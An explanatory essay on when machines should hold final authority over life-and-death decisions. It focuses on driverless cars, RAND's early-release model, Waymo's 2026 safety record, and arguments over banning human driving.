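# When to Trust AI with Control over Safety-Critical Decisions: The Long-Run Risk-Benefit Argument

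## What it means to give a machine control of a safety decision

A safety-critical decision is one that can kill or seriously injure someone if it is wrong. Examples include a driver's decision to pull out of a side road, a surgeon's choice of where to cut, and an officer's judgment of whether an aircraft on a radar screen is hostile. People used to make nearly all such decisions, but machines now make a growing share. Many people make the long-run argument that machines will in time cause fewer deaths than people do and should then be given control, even though they will sometimes fail badly. The strength of this argument depends on numbers and on what "control" means, because the word covers several different arrangements between a person and a machine.

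Engineers usually apply the term "safety-critical" to equipment. IEEE's *Safety Critical* defines it as covering systems, functions and components whose failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. Developers of such equipment must meet special requirements for design and verification and produce evidence of reliability before deployment. Under NASA's criteria, software can qualify even if it only limits the damage after a hazardous event. Safety-critical decisions are a narrower category than safety-critical systems, because a part such as a brake cable can be safety-critical without deciding anything. The long-run argument also concerns deaths and injuries, so property damage plays little part in it.

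### Who has the last word

Final authority is the power to have one's decision carried out when human and machine disagree. While they agree, an outside observer can't tell which of them holds it. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly observes that people are content to let machines decide as long as the decisions are good, and want to intervene only when they disagree with the machine's choice. An override is one party, human or machine, cancelling the other's decision. Sorting machines by final authority gives four arrangements.

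In the simplest arrangement, the machine advises. A maps app proposes a route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Some military drones work under a stricter version, in which the system reaches a decision and waits for an operator to approve it. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) lists this as "management by consent."

A machine may instead act while a human keeps the power to override it. Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver touches the brake. The drone equivalent is "management by exemption", in which the system starts to carry out its decision and the operator can stop it. The human still has final authority, but can use it only if they notice the problem in time.

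A machine can also have the power to override a person. An ignition interlock tests a driver's breath and keeps the engine from starting if the alcohol reading is too high. The driver does all of the driving, but the machine has final authority over whether the trip begins. Similarly, positive train control stops train drivers from speeding on curves, and some aircraft systems can override pilots.

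Finally, a machine may act alone. An airbag has to inflate before anyone in the car can decide whether it should, so there is no human decision at that moment for the machine's action to conflict with. People made their choice earlier, when they designed, approved and fitted the airbag. In Conn's article, the psychologist Joshua Greene said more generally that because people build these systems, every machine decision is in some sense one that a human delegated, and that people can control which decisions they knowingly hand over.

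How much a machine does is a separate matter from whether it has the final say. The best-known scale of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, combines the two in a single ranking of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when good design can provide plenty of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer incisions than a hand could. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. The scale also fits the ignition interlock poorly, because the device does so little that it would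 rank near the bottom, even though the driver cannot override its decision about whether the car starts.

### The SAE levels of driving

Driving has its own automation scale, which the standards body SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. Its summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. Level 0 features give warnings or momentary help. A Level 1 feature either keeps the car in its lane or manages its speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. Here, "driver assistance" means Level 2, automation that a human driver must supervise at all times. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, reduces the rule to one test: anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

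At Level 3 and above, the car drives itself. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reported that Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in their fallback. A Level 3 system, such as one that drives in traffic jams, must hand control back to a driver if it malfunctions or leaves the conditions it can handle. A Level 4 system never requires anyone to take over. The standard example is a local driverless taxi, which may have no pedals or steering wheel. Here, "driverless car" means a car of this kind, which drives itself with no human supervising, at least in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 car would do the same everywhere and in all conditions.

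These levels record who is driving, which is only a rough guide to who has final authority. Level 2 is a clear case of a machine that acts while a human can override it, and a Level 4 taxi acts alone within its area. Automatic emergency braking fits the scale badly because it can brake for a second or two when the driver has chosen not to, yet the chart puts it at Level 0. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count such a momentary intervention as driving automation because it leaves the driver's role unchanged.

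### Relying on a machine and trusting it

People rely on a machine when what happens to them depends on whether it works, as lift passengers rely on brakes they have never thought about. People trust a machine when they expect it to do well and so stop checking it. People can do either without the other. A patient may rely on a ventilator while watching it with suspicion, and a pilot may trust the autopilot but still choose to fly by hand.

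Neither one makes a machine trustworthy. Shneiderman prefers that word to "trusted" because people do trust systems that have not earned it. He would base confidence on things outsiders can inspect: records of failures and near misses, independent certification, and insurers who pay when something goes wrong. The long-run argument needs this kind of evidence, because people's feelings about a machine affect how soon they will accept it but not how many people it will kill.

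Feelings still affect who holds authority in practice. John Havens, who then directed an IEEE programme on the ethics of autonomous systems, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is a person sitting beside a system that works 99% of the time, because people stop paying attention and struggle to recover when a problem comes. Such a person's power to override the system is only formal. Fear of blame can have the same effect. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, asked at the National Academy of Engineering's forum whether doctors should be able to override a machine's diagnosis, and said it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong."

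### Meehl and the broken leg

The case for letting a formula overrule an expert predates modern computing. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the length of the sentence, were favourable. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces figures comparing this count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also left many doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

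The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and similar work in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later judged that the exception's statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). Nearly all of the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

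In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians in predicting health and human behaviour. They counted a win only if the gap in accuracy was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were ties. In most studies the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. The eight studies they won had no obvious feature in common, so they did not point to any field in which experts could expect to do better.

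Grove and Meehl argued that when an equation and a clinician disagree, one of them must have final authority, although they did not use that term. They were answering colleagues who often told them that the dispute was needless because a sensible clinician uses both methods. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Someone has to decide in advance which forecast to follow, and it is reasonable to choose the method that tends to be right.

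Meehl allowed an exception, which psychologists still call the broken-leg case. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so the observer should overrule it. People who overrule a formula generally believe they have found such an exception, but the evidence suggests that they do so too often. The clinicians in the meta-analysis usually had extra information that might have revealed exceptions, yet they were seldom more accurate than the formulas. In one study in Meehl's book, college counsellors who saw the formula's forecast of a student's grades before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was only of borderline significance.

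This research supports the long-run argument only indirectly. The formulas made forecasts from facts people had already collected; they did not have to detect a pedestrian in the rain and brake. Comparing methods by the number of correct predictions also treats all errors as equally bad. In the parole study, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at one kind of prediction and much worse at the other, so the choice between them depends partly on which error does more harm. In safety-critical decisions, the rare cases a formula does not account for may be the ones in which people die.

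### The argument in five steps

The long-run argument extends Meehl's comparison from forecasts to actions, and from the formulas of one moment to machines that get better. Set out in full, it runs:

1. People make deadly mistakes at a fairly steady rate.
2. Machines that do the same task improve over time.
3. A break-even point will therefore come, the moment at which a machine's rate of harm falls below that of the people it would replace.
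4. The harm that machines prevent after that point will exceed the harm they do before it, together with the harm from their rare failures later on.
5. Control over these decisions should therefore pass to machines.

A critic can reject any of the five. One objection to the first is that the human benchmark, meaning the rate of human-caused harm in comparable conditions, may itself fall. Shneiderman points out that modest additions such as collision avoidance make cars safer while a person still drives. The benchmark also depends on which people it covers. For example, an average over all drivers includes drunk drivers.

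The second step can fail because progress can reverse. Google Flu Trends, a system for predicting flu outbreaks, did well at first, but its developers had not foreseen how search algorithms and users' behaviour would change, and Google withdrew it. Even steady improvement does not guarantee the third step. Suppose a machine starts at ten deaths per unit of use, and its rate falls by two in the first year and by half as much each year after that. It improves every year, but its rate never falls below six. If people cause five deaths per unit of use, the machine never reaches the break-even point. A critic may also accept that the machine will reach that point but deny that anyone could tell when it had. Crash data from driverless cars illustrate this difficulty.

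The fourth step compares total harm. A critic can dispute how many people die while the machines are still learning, how bad the rare failures are, and whether a hundred deaths in one disaster should weigh the same as a hundred separate ones. Havens told Conn that humans should stay in the loop until systems can show that removing them is beneficial "more often than not". That test counts occasions and ignores how much harm each involves, so a machine could pass it by preventing many small injuries and still kill more people than it saved.

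The fifth step moves from what would reduce harm to what people ought to do, so a critic can accept all the earlier numbers and still reject it. Some objections don't depend on death counts, such as the belief that a person should answer for any decision to kill. Others concern the word "control", because the conclusion requires the machine to do more than advise but doesn't specify how much more. For example, a safety record that justifies letting a machine brake for an inattentive driver may not justify removing the pedals.

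## The long-run calculation: deaths from early use against deaths from waiting

The fourth step of the long-run argument compares the deaths machines cause if people adopt them early with the deaths people cause while everyone waits for better machines. The best-known attempt to compare them concerns driving. RAND, a US policy research organisation, first made the case in words, without calculating the totals. Its *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argued that holding out for perfection would keep "far-from-perfect human drivers behind the wheel" while crashes killed about 30,000 Americans a year. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats the same point as perhaps the strongest argument against studying the ethics of these cars at all, since people would die during any delay the research caused.

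### The RAND model

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified the argument in November 2017. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares three policies for letting consumers buy driverless cars. Under Improve10, the cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, so that they cause nine deaths over a distance in which average drivers would cause ten. Under Improve75 and Improve90, regulators hold the cars back until they are 75% or 90% safer.

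The answer depends on several things nobody knew in 2017, so users of the model supply their own guesses. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list these unknowns: how fast driving would grow without driverless cars, whether human-driven cars become safer, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. Upgrades matter because new software can improve a whole fleet at once, while a car that can't receive it keeps its original faults for as long as it stays on the road. The model estimates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars for each set of guesses. It does not predict which guesses are right, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios and compared the policies across them.

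In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), put the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. A passage from the report itself, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), gave a higher short-term estimate of possibly hundreds of thousands. In the long term, waiting at best led to about as many deaths as early release, and in many scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The totals were close only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

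Early use saves more lives in every scenario, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because every scenario assumes that the cars are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale. Each mile they take over from an average driver therefore saves lives from the start. Waiting can make up for the lives lost during the delay only indirectly, for instance if buyers adopt nearly perfect cars much faster. The model's inputs also don't include a crash that stops the roll-out. Said (2017) reported in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that the model left out attacks that turn cars into weapons, although Groves told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars would need strong safeguards against hacking.

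RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect. These cars go on sale in 2040, reach 80% of driving in 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones, so most of the difference of 520,000 lives comes from people starting to buy them 20 years earlier, and less from faster learning.

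RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle start-up, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. The choice of inputs deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic, which anyone can check. RAND put a version of the model online so that readers could change the inputs.

### The sum, worked through

At its simplest, the calculation multiplies the miles driven in a year by an average death rate. That average is the machines' share of driving times the machines' rate, plus the people's share times the people's rate:

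D = M × [s × m + (1 − s) × h]

Here D is deaths in the year, M is miles driven, s is the machines' share of those miles, m is deaths per mile when machines drive, and h is deaths per mile when people drive. If total driving stays the same, the lives saved in a year are M × s × (h − m). The long-run total is the sum of these savings over all years.

Suppose human driving kills 40,000 people a year. Driverless cars go on sale in year 1, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and this safety margin grows by 10 percentage points a year. Their share of driving is 5% in year 1 and rises by 5 percentage points a year. The last column shows what happens if a disaster in year 2 freezes both share and safety at that year's levels.

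| Year | Share of driving | Safer than people by | Lives saved that year | Total saved | Total if frozen after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 1,800 | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 3,200 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 5,000 | 11,000 | 3,400 |
| 6 | 30% | 60% | 7,200 | 18,200 | 4,200 |
| 7 | 35% | 70% | 9,800 | 28,000 | 5,000 |
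| 8 | 40% | 80% | 12,800 | 40,800 | 5,800 |

By the end of year 8, early release has saved 40,800 lives. A country that waits for cars to be 90% safer has saved none, because the cars don't reach that standard until year 9. If the threshold were 75%, the first cars would go on sale in year 8 and save 1,600 lives that year. If the disaster happens, early release saves only 5,800 lives.

Savings start slowly because they depend on the cars' share of driving multiplied by how much safer they are, and both begin small. Nearly a third of the eight-year total comes in the last year. The gap between early release and waiting then keeps growing for some time. If the cars stay at 90% safer from year 9, and under either policy their share rises by 5 points a year from release until they do all the driving, the cars released later reach that point in year 28. By then, early release would have saved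 642,000 lives and waiting would have saved 378,000.

### What has happened since 2017

The consumer cars that RAND imagined for 2020 did not arrive, but driverless taxis did. Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its cars were driving about 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

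Waymo's quarterly mileage is roughly 0.006% of American driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles. Those figures imply about 820 billion miles of driving a quarter. In the worked example, machines do 5% of the driving in their first year, some 800 times Waymo's share.

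On safety, Waymo's cars have already surpassed the Improve10 starting point. Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Neither figure measures deaths, which are too rare in a fleet of this size to show whether the cars prevent them. If Waymo's cars did prevent deaths at about the rate they seem to prevent injury crashes, they would be saving one or two lives a year, and a fleet five times as large would save about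 eight.

The human benchmark has also changed. US road deaths rose by nearly 30% between 2014 and 2022, to 42,514, according to IIHS's *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset*. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) reported that the death rate later fell to its lowest since 2014. RAND's 2017 baseline was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the automotive consultant Partha Goswami notes in *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment* (2026). A car 10% safer than that would be only about 4% safer than the average driver of early 2026. Goswami also points out that the US still has no national safety threshold for these cars, so none of RAND's three policies has been tested.

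### Whether machines need the road to improve

Kalra compared driverless cars to teenagers with new licences. Society lets beginners drive at a fairly low standard because they need practice to improve, and cars would likewise learn from the odd situations they met on the road. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses young drivers to make the opposite point. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Its roads might be more dangerous than today's, because young drivers are now a small minority, mature within a few years, and share the road with older drivers who often compensate for their mistakes.

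Waymo's record is consistent with learning on the road. Its cars had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 the quarter before, even though they drove 18% more miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. But the rate would also fall if engineers were improving the software mainly through simulation and closed-track testing.

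Waymo's results count against the idea that learning requires millions of cars. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread deployment was implausible, yet Waymo achieved a large reduction in crashes with a few thousand cars in a limited number of cities. If the software can learn most of what it needs from small fleets, a country could keep early use small and still get better cars. The wait would then be shorter and would cause fewer deaths than RAND's scenarios suggest.

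Early release can save more lives than waiting even without this assumption. In the worked example, the cars improve at the same pace whether or not anyone uses them, but early release still saves far more lives because the cars are safer than human drivers from the start and have more time to spread.

Improvement may also stop. Koopman warns that any software update, change of equipment or move into a new area can undermine the earlier safety record. If the cars in the example never got beyond 10% safer, early release would save 7,200 lives in eight years instead of 40,800. Waiting would save none, because cars stuck at 10% would never meet a 90% standard. A stall alone would not make waiting the better policy, but other effects could wipe out the smaller gain from early release.

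### Cheap rides and extra miles

One such effect is extra travel. The worked example holds total driving constant, but driverless cars may be cheap to run, so people may travel more. Koopman argues that total deaths could then rise even if the cars are moderately safer per mile, and would judge them by deaths per head of population rather than per mile.

By the formula, a car that is 10% safer than a person loses its benefit once it drives about 11% more miles than the human driving it replaces. A car that is 50% safer can drive twice as many miles before that happens, and one that is 80% safer can drive five times as many. The objection is therefore serious for cars that barely pass Improve10 but weak for cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be. Kalra and Groves included the effect on travel demand among their inputs, and early release still did at least as well as waiting in the long term.

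Some of the extra driving carries no passengers. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that rate, each mile a passenger travels takes nearly two miles of driving. Applying this to the IIHS crash rates reduces Waymo's advantage from 68% per mile driven to about 40% per mile with a passenger aboard. The adjustment is rough because it combines data from different periods and places, and taxis with human drivers also run empty for part of the day.

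The calculation also depends on how people would have travelled otherwise. Public transport causes fewer deaths per passenger-mile than cars do, so a passenger who switches from the bus to a driverless taxi may be taking a greater risk, even if the taxi is safer than a human driver. But a reader replying to Koopman pointed out that some passengers would be making trips they could not or would not have made before. A count of deaths leaves out the value of those trips to the people who take them.

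### Other ways to save the same lives

RAND compared releasing driverless cars early with releasing them later. Governments can also reduce deaths in other ways, and many countries already have lower road death rates than the US with human drivers. In 2019 the US had more than twice as many road deaths per head as the average of 29 high-income countries, according to IIHS. In the worked example, halving the death toll would save 20,000 lives a year, but early release doesn't save that many in a year until year 12.

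Americans' high traffic death rate is partly due to how much they drive. *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm* (Litman, 2025) argues that total travel is a risk factor, so better public transport, road pricing and denser development should count as safety measures. IIHS has proposed a 30% reduction in deaths by 2030. In the example, that would save 12,000 lives a year, about as many as early release saves in year 8. Some of the technology is already available, such as ignition interlocks and speed limiters, which keep a car within the legal speed limit.

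These measures are often cheap but unpopular. The same reader who replied to Koopman said that a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways would prevent crashes, but doubted that society would or should accept it. Americans have had decades to adopt lower limits, and road deaths still rose by nearly 30% between 2014 and 2022. Supporters of driverless cars can reasonably reply that the cars may save more lives than such rules, because people want to ride in them and would vote against the rules.

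The case for other measures is even stronger outside rich countries. Road crashes kill more than 1.3 million people a year worldwide, and under 3% of those deaths happen in the US. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities, cites one forecast that self-driving cars could make up 20% of the global market by 2040, and expects a lower figure in low- and middle-income countries. It also reports a quick calculation by the funder Open Philanthropy in which a road safety programme backed by Bloomberg returned about 1,100 times its cost. The evidence behind such estimates is uneven. An earlier evaluation had credited the programme with reducing drunk driving, among other effects, but Rethink Priorities could not trace the fall in China's road deaths after 2011 specifically to less drunk driving.

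A country can use both speed limits and self-driving cars, so success with speed limits is not in itself a reason to delay the cars. But it raises the standard a car must meet to be safer than human drivers. If such measures halved the human death rate, a car built to be 10% safer than today's drivers would have nearly twice the death rate of the drivers it replaced, and a fixed Improve10 standard would still allow it.

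### Backlash

Kalra and Groves worried about a public backlash, which their model could not fully capture. In the RAND article, Kalra said that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and bring "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", even if the car involved was relatively safe. Groves told the Chronicle that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". For this reason, they did not recommend a 10% threshold outright in their report. They concluded that a standard between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect might save the most lives.

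In the worked example, a lasting freeze reverses the result. Early release is still ahead at the end of year 8, with 5,800 lives saved against none. But the country that waited releases its better cars in year 9, and by the end of year 11 it has saved 10,800 lives against 8,200. By year 28, waiting has saved 378,000 lives and early release 21,800. If early release carries a risk of about 43% of such a freeze and waiting carries none, the two policies save the same number of lives on average by year 28. If the freeze ended sooner, the risk would have to be higher than that for waiting to save more lives on average.

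So far, backlashes seem to have hurt individual companies more than the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise then mishandled its data about the crash. Uber later sold its self-driving unit and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis, but Waymo kept growing. Waymo halted its freeway service for more than two months in 2026. Its quarterly rides in California fell by 3%, but its monthly rides there reached a record in September.

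These were small shocks to a small industry, and a larger fleet will have more crashes for people to be angry about. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, though the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. If machines did all the driving in the worked example and were 90% safer than people, they would still kill 4,000 people a year, or about 11 a day.

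The pattern of deaths may matter as much as their number. Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman expects the public to pay far more attention to the dead children than to the 30,000 lives saved. Real patterns would be less extreme, but a visible cluster of deaths among pedestrians or cyclists could do similar damage to public support.

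The case for early release depends more on this assumption than on any other. If cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale, a lasting freeze is the only failure in the worked example that makes waiting clearly better. Even then, it favours waiting only if early release makes a freeze more likely. If the public would ban driverless cars after one terrible crash, it might do so whether the cars were 10% or 90% safer, and waiting would then only postpone the ban. Better cars would crash less often, which should lower the risk of a ban, but Kalra and Groves had no measurement of how quickly that risk falls as safety improves, so their middle ground has no specific number.

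## Whether safer machines would oblige people to give up control

RAND's calculation was about when driverless cars should go on sale. It doesn't require anyone to stop driving, so it doesn't establish the last step of the long-run argument, that control should pass to machines. Several philosophers have tried to justify that step by arguing that once a machine endangers other people less than a human driver does, anyone who insists on driving is putting others at risk for no good reason.

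### Drunk robots

In the best-known version of this argument, *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) argued that selling driverless cars is wrong while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They argued that once the cars pose less risk to people other than the driver, human driving becomes wrong and should be made illegal. Because the same threshold applies to both, there is in principle no period in which people may choose freely between a safer driverless car and driving themselves.

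The argument depends on why drunk driving is wrong. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but not the extra danger from a drunk driver, because people can travel just as well without it. If a driverless car could make the same trip more safely, a sober driver would be impaired by comparison, and the extra danger from that driver would also be unnecessary.

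Sparrow and Howard foresaw two kinds of lawsuit that could push the law in this direction. In the first, someone takes the wheel of a car that could have driven itself and injures another person. The victim sues, arguing that taking the wheel was negligent, and wins by showing that the software was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation. After such a ruling, switching the software off would be legally risky, and pressure for a ban would grow. In the second, victims or the government sue the manufacturer for selling an unsafe product, either because the car can't drive itself or because it lets people take over. Once software is safer than people, a manufacturer can foresee that a manual mode will cause injuries, so offering one would fall below the standard of care it owes.

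They did not expect an immediate ban on human driving, because the average American car was 11.4 years old when they wrote and many owners are attached to theirs. They thought governments were more likely to require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual mode, or to ban manual driving in cars that can drive themselves. Insurers and hire companies might act first by charging more for cars with a steering wheel.

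### Four conditions for a duty

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, thought that Sparrow and Howard had asserted this claim with little argument, and set out to supply one. In their version, a duty to stop driving arises only under four conditions:

1. Driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones.
2. They cost about the same.
3. They serve people's purposes about as well and as reliably.
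4. They put other people at less risk of death and injury.

If the conditions hold, the argument runs:

1. If one means to a goal puts others at significantly higher risk of death and injury than another that is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, people must not use the riskier one.
2. Driving an ordinary car puts others at significantly higher risk than travelling in a driverless one.
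3. Driverless cars serve the goals of car travel at least as well.
4. So, if driverless cars are as readily available, driving puts others at significantly higher risk than a comparably effective alternative.
5. So, once driverless cars are also comparable in cost, people must not drive ordinary cars to reach those goals.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Bhargava and Berkey defend by asking why drunk driving is wrong. People who have been drinking must not drive, even if they have to wait until they are sober or find someone else to take them home. So people must sometimes accept a modest burden to spare others a significant risk. The first premise is less demanding, because it applies only when the safer choice is about as burdensome as the riskier one.

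They give no formula for a "significantly" higher risk, but suggest that even 5% or 10% more is significant when a large population bears it. A human driver is about 11% more dangerous than a car that barely meets RAND's Improve10 standard, so such a car could create a duty to stop driving as soon as it went on sale, if the other three conditions held.

As of 2026, safer machines do not oblige people to give up control. Bhargava and Berkey are writing about Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, whereas Waymo's taxis serve only certain cities. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that these taxis have also cost more in San Francisco than ride services with human drivers.

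Cost also varies from person to person. Someone who already owns an ordinary car would pay far more to replace it than to keep driving it, and a 25% higher fare may be modest for a rich person but not for a poor one. So Bhargava and Berkey would not ban driving outright as soon as the conditions were met. While driverless cars remained more expensive, governments could offer tax credits for them, tax ordinary cars more heavily and buy back old ones. Once prices were comparable, governments could ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads, but should still allow sales of used ones for a time.

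Better access to transport is a reason to allow driverless cars, but it adds little to the case for banning human driving. Streetsblog NYC's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) lists older people, disabled people, night-shift workers and residents of areas with poor public transport among those with most to gain from driverless cars. But a blind person who can already hail one gains no further mobility when the neighbours have to stop driving. In a rural area that no driverless taxi serves, a ban would leave people who depend on driving with no way to get around.

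### The comparison with vaccination

Many wrong acts are legal, so a duty to stop driving would not by itself justify a ban. Bhargava and Berkey argue for a ban by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. People who refuse a vaccine may infect others, and protecting a whole population from a very contagious virus requires vaccinating more than 90% to 95% of it. Driverless cars may likewise protect people better as they become more common, because they could exchange information and coordinate their movements. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that the cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10% adoption, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Between 50% and 90%, every ten percentage points of adoption would save about 3,000 more lives a year on average, compared with 1,100 for the first ten. Anyone who kept driving would therefore reduce the protection of those who had switched.

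They consider a car mandate easier to justify than a vaccine mandate because it doesn't intrude on anyone's body. They also say that a vaccine replaces one risk with a smaller one of a different kind, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk that people already run. The claim about cars is doubtful. Zipper mentions driverless cars that drove into flood water and through a crime scene where police had drawn their guns, which human drivers would be unlikely to do. People who switch to driverless cars may run less risk overall but still take on some new risks, as vaccinated people do.

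### The doctors' campaign

In December 2025, Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania, made a version of the argument in a New York Times essay. He was impressed by Waymo's crash data and compared the situation to a drug trial. Doctors end a trial early if the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin saw a similar imperative to expand the use of driverless cars quickly.

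Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on a security blog, paired this argument with one that used the same comparison to argue the opposite. A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* argued that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as tests of driverless cars, and that a drug company could not excuse those deaths by saying that people would have died of the disease anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling, but the second is weaker. As several readers replied, the people who monitor a trial compare deaths among patients who get the drug with deaths among those who don't, so deaths alone would not stop the trial.

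Slotkin's comparison to a drug trial is also imperfect. A trial normally assigns consenting patients to treatments at random, whereas Waymo chose where its cars would drive, and the pedestrians around them never agreed to take part. Ending a trial early also lets patients have the drug without forcing anyone to take it, so the comparison supports allowing more driverless cars on the roads but not banning human drivers.

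The doctors' campaign has asked governments to allow driverless cars, but not to ban human driving. In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, they urged state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with evidence-based rules, and objected to efforts to block driverless taxis in places such as New York and Massachusetts. They also wanted federal rules requiring every company to report standardised safety data, because only Waymo was publishing the kind that clinicians need.

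Some critics questioned Slotkin's motives. Schneier wrote that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Axios reported that Slotkin had co-founded a venture firm, Scrub Capital. The firm invests in young health care companies, which does not obviously give Slotkin a stake in driverless taxis. According to Axios, Slotkin denied that anyone was paying either organiser for their advocacy or that either had a financial interest in a driverless-car company.

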